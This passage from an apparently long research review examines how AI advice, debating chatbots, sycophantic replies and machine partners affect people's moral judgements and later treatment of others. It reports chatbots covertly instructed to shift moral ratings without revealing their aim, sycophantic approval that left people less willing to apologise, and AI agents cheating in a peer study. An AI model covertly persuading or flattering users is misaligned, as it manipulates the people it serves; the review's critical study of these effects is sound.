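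These participants knew only that there was an even chance that an AI had written the advice, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance. Leib and colleagues told other participants exactly where the advice came from, but this had no effect. People who knew that a machine had advised them to lie reported 4.61 on average. Disclosure is a popular remedy for the risks of AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for chatbots.

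People who had read advice to lie clearly behaved worse, and their judgement seemed laxer too. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated overreporting at 41 for how justifiable it was, compared with 28 among those who had read honest advice. They also thought it more appropriate (34 against 26) and more common. But they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so their laxer judgement may have resulted from lying, since someone who has just lied for a pound has a motive to find lying justifiable.

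The failure of honest advice also suggests that people weren't learning what is right. If they took moral guidance from a text, a text in favour of honesty should have made at least some of the liars more honest. An excuse is useful only to people who are tempted to lie. Participants put some of the responsibility for their report on the adviser, about 28 points out of 100 for an AI and 27 for a person, so an AI seems to serve as an excuse about as well as a person does. The experiment fits better with the idea that advisers let people do what they already wanted than with the scheme Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan proposed in 2021, in which advisers change what people believe to be right.

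The experiment can't show how often machines would give such advice by themselves. GPT-J gave it because the researchers had trained it on texts by people with a financial interest in dishonesty.

### Following advice without being convinced

Scepticism, like disclosure, may not protect people from the influence of AI advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday moral dilemmas. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice changed participants' minds just as much. In the second, participants interacted with a real model, and neither its past performance nor their trust in it affected how persuasive it was.

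In the third study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no better than no reasons did, although absurd ones may have made people less likely to follow the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to each reply separately, and follow advice that looks good enough.

Someone who defers in this way hasn't necessarily lowered her standards, since she would presumably have followed a stricter recommendation too. For that one decision she has used the adviser's standard instead of her own, so whether she behaves better or worse depends on the adviser. In these studies, expected safeguards such as distrust of machines or attention to an adviser's record didn't work. People seemed to resist only obvious nonsense, which fluent chatbots rarely produce.

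### Arguing for a moral theory

The bare recommendations in those studies were about single cases. A chatbot that argues for the same principle in case after case might change how a person thinks about morality in general. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and another to argue from utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they make people better off overall.

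In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again on their own.

In ten of the dilemmas, causing a harm breaks a moral rule but brings about more good than it costs, so the two theories conflict. The other ten describe similar harms with a smaller benefit, and both theories reject them. This allows researchers to separate two inclinations with a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013. If C is the share of harms a person rejects when the theories agree and I is the share she rejects when they conflict, then

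- her utilitarian inclination is U = C − I
- her deontological inclination is D = I / (1 − U)

U measures how much a better outcome sways a person's judgment. D measures how often she rejects harm when outcomes don't settle the case for her. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms when the theories agree and six of the ten when they conflict has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. If she later rejects the harm in only three of the conflicting cases, U doubles to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75.

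Lyu and colleagues standardised these scores, so their results are roughly in standard deviations. The deontological chatbot raised D by 0.83, and two weeks later D was still 0.60 above its starting level. The utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.84, and 0.68 of that remained after two weeks. Neither chatbot reliably changed the inclination it wasn't arguing for.

These shifts are large for about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Everyone talked to one of the two chatbots, so the study can't show exactly how much each version changed people's answers, or how much the answers would have changed just from repeating the questions. But the study assigned people to the chatbots at random, and the two groups still differed at the last session by d = 0.53 on deontology and 0.73 on utilitarianism, so at least one of the chatbots must have had a lasting effect on the answers.

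Whether it had a lasting effect on anyone's principles is less clear, because all three sessions used the same 20 dilemmas. Somebody who has talked a case through and settled on a verdict may just remember the verdict. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, and conclude that people had internalised the arguments. New dilemmas in the last session would have been a much better test of that conclusion.

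Their second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.77) and lower on U (d = 0.75), and those who used the utilitarian one scored higher on U (d = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The stronger deontological inclination was associated with less willingness to vote for any of them, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The stronger utilitarian inclination made no significant difference.

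The policy results suggest that the chatbot's influence went beyond the verdicts people remembered. However, the estimates cover only the part of that influence that ran through the measured inclination, and they are valid only if no other difference between people explains both their inclination and their politics. They don't show that people who talked to the deontological chatbot were more opposed to the policies overall.

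It is hard to call these changes a fall in moral standards. People who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot accepted more harm for a greater good, which a deontologist would see as a decline and a utilitarian as progress. People in the other group became less willing to accept harm, and their opposition to torture and compulsory vaccination suggests a move towards a different theory of what makes acts wrong rather than generally stricter or laxer standards.

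### Arguing for leniency or strictness

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a fall in moral standards, because its participants judged particular acts. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

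After each scenario, participants had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, speaking to it and reading its replies. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change their rating. Its instructions were to present itself as neutral, use questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

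The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for example by bringing up the pressure the manager was under, and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random.

| Conversation | People | First rating | Just afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
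| Harmless topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot seems to have moved people in whichever direction it argued, and they liked it no less than the one that talked about pets. But choosing the direction from the first rating can make chance look like persuasion. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. Suppose a student would normally give the manager a 6, but has just quarrelled with her own boss and gives him a harsher 8. The chatbot then argues for leniency. Two weeks later she has calmed down and gives him a 6, so the chatbot appears to have moved her by two points.

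Low ratings tend to drift upwards in the same way, and the chatbot argued for strictness in those cases. This is regression to the mean. When researchers select measurements because they are high or low, the next ones tend to be closer to the average. The problem isn't visible in the bottom row of the table, because that row mixes high and low first ratings, whose drifts cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the scenarios with harmless conversations into those people had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly in the first few minutes, but ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about did. So regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

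The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings that no chatbot had argued about fell anyway (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues agree is regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, which the researchers take as a sign that the persuasion had lasted. But if the untouched ratings were falling and the others were not, the gap between them was closing. If the effect lasted, the persuaded ratings should still have been lower at the end than untouched ratings that had started equally high. The researchers did not test this in their check, which compares only the first ratings with the second and the second with the third.

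Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. They base this on larger effect sizes, but the change between the second and third ratings was not significant.

Even the immediate effect might be due to discussion alone. People who discuss a case with anyone for five minutes may think of circumstances they had overlooked and give a less extreme rating. To rule this out, the study would have needed a chatbot that discussed the same scenarios without pushing either way.

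Taken at face value, the lenient conversations lowered a moral standard by about half a point out of nine, but they did not significantly reduce the punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. The same people also became stricter about other acts, because the researchers had told the chatbot to argue that way. The experiment shows that a chatbot with hidden instructions can shift moral judgements, at least briefly, but we can't infer from it which way an ordinary chatbot would shift them.

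### The example a robot sets

A machine can set a bad example without doing anything wrong. If someone tells a robot to fetch the cup and there are two cups, the robot needs to ask which one. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, point out that dialogue software often produces such questions automatically, before the rest of the system has checked whether the task is acceptable. A robot told to punch Sean may therefore ask which Sean. Even if it then refuses, it has already given the impression that it was willing.

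In one experiment, 58 Americans watched short videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper in a laboratory. In one video, a person asked Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, the person asked Pepper to inspect the computer, and it asked which of the two to inspect. Before and after watching, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 to 7. The average rating started at about 2 and rose by about one standard deviation more among those who saw the video about knocking over the computer (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60).

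This is a big effect for a ten-second video, but the robot may not have caused it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request alone could have. When someone in a laboratory calmly asks for a computer to be knocked over, it suggests that there is a good reason. A third video, in which the robot refused or stayed silent, would have separated the effect of the request from that of the reply.

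Even if the robot's question did influence participants, it may have changed their minds about the facts rather than their moral standards. They may have concluded that the computers were broken or unimportant, or that the robot's designers had a reason to let it knock things over. Someone who thinks it is fine to knock over a worthless computer can be as strict about property as before. Jackson and Williams list several such inferences and say they don't know which ones people made. They also measured only opinions, just after the video.

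The remedy is fairly simple: the software should check whether a request is morally acceptable before asking about its details. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a system that does this, which its developers tested by showing similar videos to 81 Americans.

A more direct test would have people watch an AI agent cheat and then give them a chance to cheat too. No published experiment seems to have done this, although anyone who gives an agent a dishonest task and reads the result is in much the same position as the participants would be. The 2021 review's evidence that adults mostly don't copy machines came from tasks in which nobody gains by copying.

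*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports such a test with AI agents in place of people. Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated when their partner was silent, 66.2% when it was dishonest and 55.7% when it was honest, but the results varied widely between models. Some models cheated nearly every time and others never did, regardless of the partner, while the share of DeepSeek agents that cheated ranged from 45% with an honest partner to 98% with a dishonest one. These results don't show how people would react, but the test would be easy to adapt for them, with a human cheat as a comparison. It would then show whether a good example from a machine encourages honesty any more than good advice did.

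### Being told you were right

Chatbots give approval more readily than anything else, so its effects matter more in everyday life than those of a specially instructed debater. Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of approval in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For some participants but not others, the researchers had set the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as commercial models do.

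Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the imagined disputes, those who had read approval rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right than those who had read criticism, and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to make amends. For real conflicts, the differences were smaller, at about 1 point and 0.5 points respectively. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

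Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't change how much it affected their judgement, just as it had made no difference to the people whom GPT-J advised to lie. Participants did consider the same words less trustworthy when they thought a machine had written them. A warm, humanlike tone didn't change the effect either. Approval had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which is a concern because participants often described the chatbot that flattered them as fair and honest.

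People also rated the approving chatbot's replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again, so a company that made its chatbot more critical might lose customers. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct the problem and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before companies release a model.

The experiments show a difference between the effects of approval and criticism, but not which of them caused the difference, because no group got a neutral reply or went without a reply. The approving chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical one may have made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because participants often took it as approval. A group that thought about the conflict for a few minutes without a chatbot would have avoided this problem.

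Another problem with the real conflicts is that nobody outside them knows who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case approval was accurate and an apology unnecessary. The imagined disputes are better in this respect because the forum had given a verdict, but participants had less at stake in them.

Even if approval does make people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, their moral standards may be unchanged. The approving replies mentioned the other person less often and took less account of that person's point of view. Someone who hears nothing about the harm she did has less reason to reproach herself, even if she thinks such harm is as wrong as ever. That would be moral disengagement, with the chatbot supplying the excuse people usually have to invent themselves.

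To tell whether people have lowered a moral standard or only stopped applying it to themselves, researchers would need to ask them about someone else who did what they did. If a chatbot tells a waiter who pocketed tips that he earned them, and he then sees nothing wrong with a colleague doing the same, his standard has fallen. If he reports her to the manager, he has kept the standard but exempted himself from it.

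## Carry-over to the treatment of other people

Carry-over occurs when dealing with a machine changes how someone then treats other people. For example, a customer may be curter with a bank clerk after ten minutes of typing orders to the bank's chatbot than she would have been after ten minutes with another clerk. In the largest experiments so far, people were less kind to a stranger after dealing with a machine than after dealing with a human, though it is often unclear whether the machine made them less kind or the human made them kinder.

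### Ten rounds with a bot, ten with a stranger

Harrell and Traeger expected playing with a bot to affect how people treat the next person in two ways, which can happen at once. In what they call behavioural spillover, people become more selfish or more cooperative depending on how their partner plays, whether it is a machine or a human. In emotional spillover, people feel less for a bot than for a person, whatever the bot does, and carry that weaker feeling into the next encounter.

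The researchers could tell the two routes apart because they varied the first partner's label (bot or human) separately from its script. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with that partner and then ten with a new, real person. The two studies recorded 83,411 decisions in all. The table gives odds ratios for cooperating with the new person. Its first row compares first partners labelled as bots with those labelled as human, and the other rows compare each script with a partner that chose at random.

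| First partner | Study 1: overall | Study 1: per round | Study 2: overall | Study 2: per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, not "human" | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.74 | none reported |
| Tit for tat | 3.11 | 1.20 | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Always cooperated | 1.86 | no clear change | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Always defected | no clear difference | 0.66 | no clear difference | 0.88 |

In Study 1, people who had played a bot cooperated less with the new person overall, and the gap widened over the rounds. People whose first partner had always defected began the second game cooperating about as much as those whose partner had chosen at random, but from the third round they cooperated less, and the difference grew. Partners that reciprocated or always cooperated had the opposite effect.

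A script had about the same effect whether participants thought a bot or a human was behind it. This is a little surprising, because the 2021 review by Köbis and others found that adults mostly do not copy machines. But copying isn't the only explanation, since someone whose partner has cheated him ten times in a row may just have learned to protect himself.

Study 1 probably exaggerates all these effects, because everyone played the second game with someone from the same condition. If people who had just met a defecting bot were slightly more likely to defect in the opening round, their partners would be too. Each defection would give the other player a reason to defect, so a small initial difference could become a large one as the game went on. The researchers also assigned conditions to whole sessions of about 50 people, which left only about five sessions per condition, so one unusual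 session could have affected the results.

In Study 2, the researchers assigned each of the 2,118 participants to a condition individually and paired them for the second game regardless of condition, so people who had met a bot now faced, on average, the same mix of partners as everyone else. The effect of the bot shrank but did not disappear. If half of all people would cooperate after a human partner, about 43% would cooperate after a bot at Study 2's odds ratio of 0.74, compared with 32% at Study 1's ratio. The benefit of a good first partner now wore off by about the fifth round for tit for tat and the third for a partner that always cooperated. The harm from a defecting partner appeared by the fourth round and lasted.

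The label and the script acted more or less independently, so multiplying their odds ratios gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. In Study 2, the odds of cooperating were, at least early on, about 1.4 times as high (0.74 × 1.93) for people who had played a tit-for-tat bot as for people who had played a supposed human who chose at random. The tit-for-tat bot still left people less cooperative than a supposed human who also played tit-for-tat.

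### How much of this is empathy?

Study 2 also tested the emotional route. After learning whether their first partner would be a bot or a human, but before playing, participants answered seven questions about empathy, such as whether they felt compassionate and were trying to see the world through the partner's eyes. Those who expected a bot scored 0.91 points lower.

Each extra point of empathy was associated with 12% higher odds of later cooperating with the new person. When Harrell and Traeger controlled for empathy, the odds ratio for having met a bot rose from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy accounts for about a third of the effect on a logarithmic scale.

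Even that third is uncertain, because compassionate people probably feel more for any partner and also cooperate more with strangers, and the researchers did not measure how compassionate participants were to begin with. The scores in this analysis also measure feelings toward the first partner. Feeling little for a bot is not a moral failing, and the analysis does not show that anyone felt less for the stranger.

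The researchers also mention that people may see bots as more predictable than humans. Someone who switches from a bot to a human may then find the human risky and defect out of caution. She would be treating the stranger worse without thinking it any more acceptable to exploit him. The game measures only how people act, so it can't show whether their view of what is acceptable has changed.

### Rating a stranger's joke

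*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in a task where participants had no reason to fear exploitation. Participants spent two and a half minutes with a partner thinking up a funny caption for a photo. Some thought the partner was an AI and others a fellow participant, but it was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions when it was posing as a human. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!" from 1 to 10, believing that another participant called Taylor had written it.

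People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings, though the effect was small (d = 0.24 in both studies). The researchers recruited 1,261 people, but the main analysis of the second study covers only the 526 who passed a comprehension check. Including everyone gave much the same result.

In the second study, participants gave one rating for Taylor to see and another for the researchers alone. The private rating was also lower after participants interacted with the AI (d = 0.21), so they seem to have thought less of the caption, not just been less tactful about it.

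Rating a pun is not a moral judgement. If anything, people who had worked with an AI held Taylor to a higher standard than the others did. The result is relevant to moral standards only if harsher ratings mean less goodwill towards a stranger, and a rating of one bad pun is weak evidence of that.

Tey and colleagues think a demanding attitude carried over. When they had GPT-4 classify the conversations, it rated people as more demanding with the supposed AI, more inclined to treat it as a means to an end, and less warm, but no less polite. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that the people who were most demanding with the AI also rated Taylor most harshly.

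Participants also had the supposed AI produce more captions, and having more alternatives in mind might have made Taylor's misspelt pun seem worse by comparison. A difference in quality is unlikely to have had this effect, because a separate group of 946 people found the captions from the two conditions equally funny.

### Letting an unfair person off

*AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments in which either an AI or a human first treated the participant unfairly. Participants could then give up some of their own reward to punish an unrelated human who had done wrong. In all four, fewer did so when the unfair partner had been an AI than when it had been a human. The odds ratios below are calculated from the percentages.

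| Experiment | People | Punished after unfair AI | Punished after unfair human | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% | 0.57 |
| 2a | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% | 0.49 |
| 2b | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 0.52 |

Punishment was much more common from Experiment 2a onwards, probably because the researchers had added a third player who had behaved fairly. Punishing the unfair player now also rewarded the fair one, so these experiments measure more than willingness to punish. Even so, the odds ratio stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

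The researchers ran Experiment 2a a year before the release of ChatGPT and Experiment 2b a year after it, and the gap was about ten percentage points both times. People's growing familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to have changed it much. In Experiment 3, the first decision was about time instead of money, so the effect also carried over from one kind of unfairness to another.

*AI-induced indifference* attributes the effect to people blaming the AI less than the human for the same unfair decision, which weakened their wish to see injustice punished. Longoni (2025), one of the study's researchers, writes in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* that people seem to become desensitised to injustice. She wants companies to disclose where their AI may make unfair decisions and to let people appeal.

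But desensitisation is only one possible explanation. People who have been cheated by another person are angry, and may punish the next cheat partly for what the first one did. If an AI cheated them, they have nobody to be angry with, so they may judge the next cheat on his own conduct. If so, the unfair human made people unusually punitive, while the unfair AI didn't change their standards.

The experiments can't settle this because they had no group that skipped the first decision. Harrell and Traeger raise the related objection that, without a fair AI for comparison, contact with any AI might have had the same effect as contact with an unfair one.

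### Dancing robots and factory meals

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) asked whether machines that seem to have feelings change how people see other people. Participants in the five main studies watched or read about a machine rather than dealing with one in person. The researchers compared machines that seemed socially and emotionally capable with machines that seemed less so.

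In the first study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour, then rated several ways of treating workers, such as replacing factory meals with nutrition shakes and housing staff in tiny capsule rooms. Those who saw the robot dance supported these practices more than those who saw it do parkour (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.38). This is a change in moral judgement, since it concerns what an employer may do to people.

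The proposed explanation is assimilation, in which one example changes people's idea of the whole group. For instance, people who think about a politician caught in a scandal tend to trust politicians in general less. Kim and McGill argue that a robot with apparent feelings similarly becomes part of people's idea of what a human is and, because it still seems to have less of a mind than a person does, lowers their view of humans in general.

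In a study of 651 people, some read about a virtual therapist that responds to emotions, some about a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, and some about a simple survey tool. Only those who read about the therapist saw other people as less human, so intelligence alone did not have this effect. The therapist group averaged 3.12 on a seven-point scale of dehumanisation, compared with 2.92 for the diagnostic group and 2.86 for the survey group.

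Two further studies measured behavior. In one, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or poor at handling emotions. They then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which $25 gift card they would like to win. Of those who had read that AI was good at handling emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the other group, who were more likely to choose Costco. In the other study, 331 people read about a virtual assistant and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service staff. Of those who had read about an emotionally skilled assistant, 37% donated, compared with 50% of those who had read about a less emotionally skilled one.

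The gift card result could have another explanation, because Amazon is a technology company and an article praising AI could have made its card more attractive without affecting how anyone saw its workers. The donation result doesn't have this problem. In both studies, though, people's views of humans shifted by only about five points on a scale from 0 (an object) to 100 (a fully developed human).

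The effect also reversed when people were told that the robot had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill showed 451 people the dancing or parkour video, and told some of them that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. In that group, people who had watched the robot dance dehumanised others less than those who had watched parkour (2.83 against 3.16). Among the remaining participants, the dance viewers dehumanised others more (3.32 against 2.99).

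Psychologists call this a contrast effect. A robot that can see through walls clearly belongs in a different category from humans, so other people seem more human by comparison. The reversal is also evidence against the idea that advanced machines make people look inferior, because the more powerful robot should then have made things worse. Kim does not think AI is inherently bad for social life. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, quotes her as saying that the trouble starts when people unconsciously judge humans and machines by the same standard of humanness.

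### Less kind, or just less company?

Sharon Ng of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and two colleagues think the damage comes from machines replacing human staff. They compared automated shops, hotels and restaurants with ones run by people. According to NTU's *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026), customers of the automated services felt less connected to other people and were less willing to donate or volunteer. The difference largely disappeared when people were first reminded of their relationships, imagined shopping with family or friends, or learned that the business had introduced AI for its customers' benefit.

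Unlike the studies of bots and captions, one experiment in this series had a control group. Some of its 390 participants imagined an automated grocery shop, others imagined one with staff, and the control group described their most recent shopping trip. All could then write an encouraging letter to orphans. The letters averaged 28.7 words after the automated shop, 32.5 after the staffed one and 33.5 in the control group.

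It is unclear whether the automated shop made people less generous or human staff made them more generous. Taken at face value, the differences in letter length indicate that the automated shop had the effect. But letter length varied widely, with standard deviations of 35 to 45 words. With about 130 people per group, differences of four or five words could easily arise by chance, although the researchers' own test found them significant.

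The results do not seem to be due to chance, since Tey and colleagues found their effect twice and *AI-induced indifference* reports an effect in four experiments. However, the original researchers ran all of these repeats, and any flaw in a design will recur each time the same team uses it. An independent replication that includes a group with no first encounter would be more informative than another experiment of the same kind.

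### What might be carrying over

If people simply copied the standard of whoever they had just dealt with, it wouldn't matter whether that partner was a machine. Copying can explain why defecting partners, bot or human, made people less cooperative, but not why people cooperated less after a bot than after a supposed human who had played the same way, or why an unfair AI and an equally unfair human affected punishment differently.

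Reduced blame fits the punishment experiments well, but in the caption task nobody had done anything blameworthy. Reduced empathy could apply more widely, since people were less warm towards the AI in the caption task and less empathetic towards bots.

A habit of giving orders could also explain the caption results, and perhaps the harsher emails that supervisors wrote after Bernays and colleagues told them to blame ChatGPT. It doesn't explain the prisoner's dilemma results, because those participants gave no orders and only chose between two options on a screen.

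People get plenty of practice at giving orders to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed about 250,000 conversations and classed users as blunt in 81.5% of them, meaning that they typed terse commands without softening. Users were polite in 5.6% and rude in only 0.9%. But people have also typed terse phrases into search engines for decades, and few would blame search engines for rudeness to other people. Bluntness towards a tool becomes a moral concern only if people stop distinguishing the tool from a person.

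The explanations also have conflicting implications for designers. Harrell and Traeger suggest that more humanlike robots might encourage empathy and so bring cooperation closer to the level people show with human partners. Kim and McGill found that machines that seemed to have more feeling made people treat humans worse. Both could be right, because people might sympathize more with a humanlike machine and also see humans as less special. An experiment to test this would have to vary how humanlike the machine is and measure both how people feel about it and how they then treat a stranger.

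Some humanlike behaviour seems to help when people and machines work together. Harrell and Traeger cite an earlier experiment by Traeger and others in which a robot that showed vulnerability improved how its human teammates talked with one another. This result is relevant to carry-over because it concerns how people behave towards other people.

### Norm leakage

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brings these findings together in a hypothesis called norm leakage. Under this hypothesis, people pick up communication habits from talking to AI and carry them into how they talk to and judge other people. Older research found influence in the opposite direction, with people bringing their everyday manners to computers.

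According to the hypothesis, a chatbot complies just as readily whether the user is polite or blunt, so she doesn't need to be polite and gets used to giving orders without explaining herself or smoothing over friction. Sycophantic replies reinforce the habit by rewarding her however she asks. She may then expect the same combination of competence and compliance from people, and get frustrated when a colleague objects or wants a reason.

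*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that people talking to each other adjust to one another's style until they reach a balance, but that in conversations between people and AI this adjustment only declined. This doesn't show how people behave in their next conversation with a human.

The direct evidence for norm leakage comes from four sets of experiments, by Harrell and Traeger, Tey, Zhang, and Kim and McGill. These experiments fit the hypothesis less closely than Gu and colleagues suggest. Only the caption studies involved a conversation with an AI, and participants were more demanding with it than with a supposed human, but no less polite. The other three sets measured cooperation, punishment and perceptions of humanness, which can all change without affecting how people talk.

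Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are in everyday life, and that researchers have barely tested who is most susceptible. They note that messaging apps already encourage brevity, which makes it hard to attribute curtness to AI. They also allow that some people may practise patience with a chatbot, or keep their habits with machines out of close relationships.

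They nevertheless propose five changes to how AI systems behave:

1. Stay neutral, without being servile, when a user gives blunt orders.
2. Respond to demeaning prompts with calm firmness instead of silent compliance.
3. Tell users when a request crosses a line of civility.
4. Be respectful without flattery or automatic agreement.
5. Make the boundary between machine and human clear, especially when a conversation passes from one to the other.

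These proposals are untested, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have unintended effects. A chatbot that objects to an insult may appear to have feelings, and if Kim and McGill's study of dancing robots is right, that could lead users to see people as less human. Objections meant to protect users' manners might then lead them to treat other people worse.

Clearer handovers look safer, and Kim and McGill also recommend them. They suggest telling customers who have been using a virtual assistant that they are about to talk to a real person like themselves. A bank could test this cheaply by giving the message to a random half of the customers who move from its chatbot to a clerk, and having people who don't know which customers got it rate how they treat the clerk. If the bank also randomly assigned some customers to go straight to a clerk, it would learn whether the chatbot had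 made anyone ruder.

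## Whether the effects build up with time

Most participants in the carry-over experiments spent minutes with a machine, but people who instruct or review AI agents for a living may spend years with them. A small effect after one session could grow with further sessions, level off, fade as the novelty wears off, or reverse. Hardly anyone has measured people's moral standards over a long period of AI use, so the evidence comes mostly from research on repeated lying and from longer chatbot studies that measured other things.

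### One first day, two futures

An invented example shows why a single measurement can't settle the matter. Suppose that a claims handler's moral standard could be scored, and that it starts at 10. Every day she works with an amoral agent, and her standard loses 2% of its height. It also recovers by 8% of its distance from 10, because her colleagues, her family and her own conscience pull it back. If her standard is S on one day, on the next it is

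S − 0.02S + 0.08(10 − S) = 0.9S + 0.8

On the first day she has nothing to recover, so her standard drops to 9.8. After that it falls more slowly each day and settles at 8, where the daily loss and the daily recovery are both 0.16. If she then stops working with the agent, she recovers half of the loss in about eight days. Without any recovery, her standard would keep falling towards zero.

| Days with the agent | Standard with recovery | Standard without recovery |
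|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| 7 | 8.96 | 8.68 |
| 28 | 8.10 | 5.68 |
| 90 | 8.00 | 1.62 |

The two scores are identical on the first day. After a week they are less than 0.3 apart, which would be easy to miss with a noisy measure, but by the fourth week the difference is obvious.

A standard that loses a share e of its value each day and recovers a share r of what it has lost settles at 10r/(e + r). An experiment with one session can estimate e at best, because estimating r requires testing people again after the contact has stopped. Lyu and colleagues did this with their debating chatbots, and about 72% of the shift towards deontology remained two weeks later. If that shift was fading at a steady rate, r was only about 2% a day. At that rate, the claims handler's standard would settle at 5 instead of 8.

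### What repetition might do

The example assumes that each day does the same proportional damage. Psychologists have several ideas about how one act affects the next, and most imply that this proportion would change over time.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. People find an unpleasant picture less upsetting the tenth time they see it, and a tenth lie may feel less bad than the first. If guilt holds people back, they should do worse things as it fades. Habituated responses usually return at least partly after a break, so a long one should undo some of the change.

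Habit formation is when people repeat an act in a familiar setting until they do it without thinking. It should take longer than habituation, and the habit should outlast its original reason. Someone who got used to inflating claims when the rewards were high would keep doing it when they were low. The norm leakage hypothesis, that people carry curt habits from chatbots to colleagues, is a claim about habit formation.

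Moral licensing is when a good deed makes people feel free to do something bad, and moral compensation is when a bad deed prompts them to do something good. If these were the main effects, people's behavior would vary around their usual standard instead of moving steadily away from it. A steady decline requires one wrong to make the next more likely, which psychologists call negative consistency.

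### Pennies in a jar

The best-known evidence for habituation to lying is an experiment that Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and two colleagues published in 2016. At University College London, 55 people looked at pictures of jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, on how much each jar held. Participants thought the partner believed that accurate advice would benefit them both. In some blocks, however, participants knew they would earn more if the partner guessed too high. The researchers estimated the size of each lie by comparing this advice with the same person's advice about the same jar when honesty paid best.

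Over 60 rounds, people's lies grew larger when lying benefited them, whether their partner gained or lost. Lies that helped the partner at the participant's expense did not grow, but people told very few of them. In a follow-up, 25 people could lie to help their partner without gaining or losing anything themselves. They told some of these lies, but the lies did not grow with repetition.

Twenty-five of the original participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers measured activity in regions associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala. When people lied for their own benefit at the partner's expense, the response in these regions to each pound of dishonesty shrank over the rounds. The more it shrank from one round to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. Participants got no feedback during the task, so they weren't simply learning how much they could lie without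 being caught.

That fits habituation well, but the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, and 25 people is a small sample. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, said in a report carried by PBS that the results needed replicating in a larger sample. The sixty rounds also took less than half an hour, so the experiment shows how lying can change within a sitting, but not over months.

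### Later attempts to find the slope

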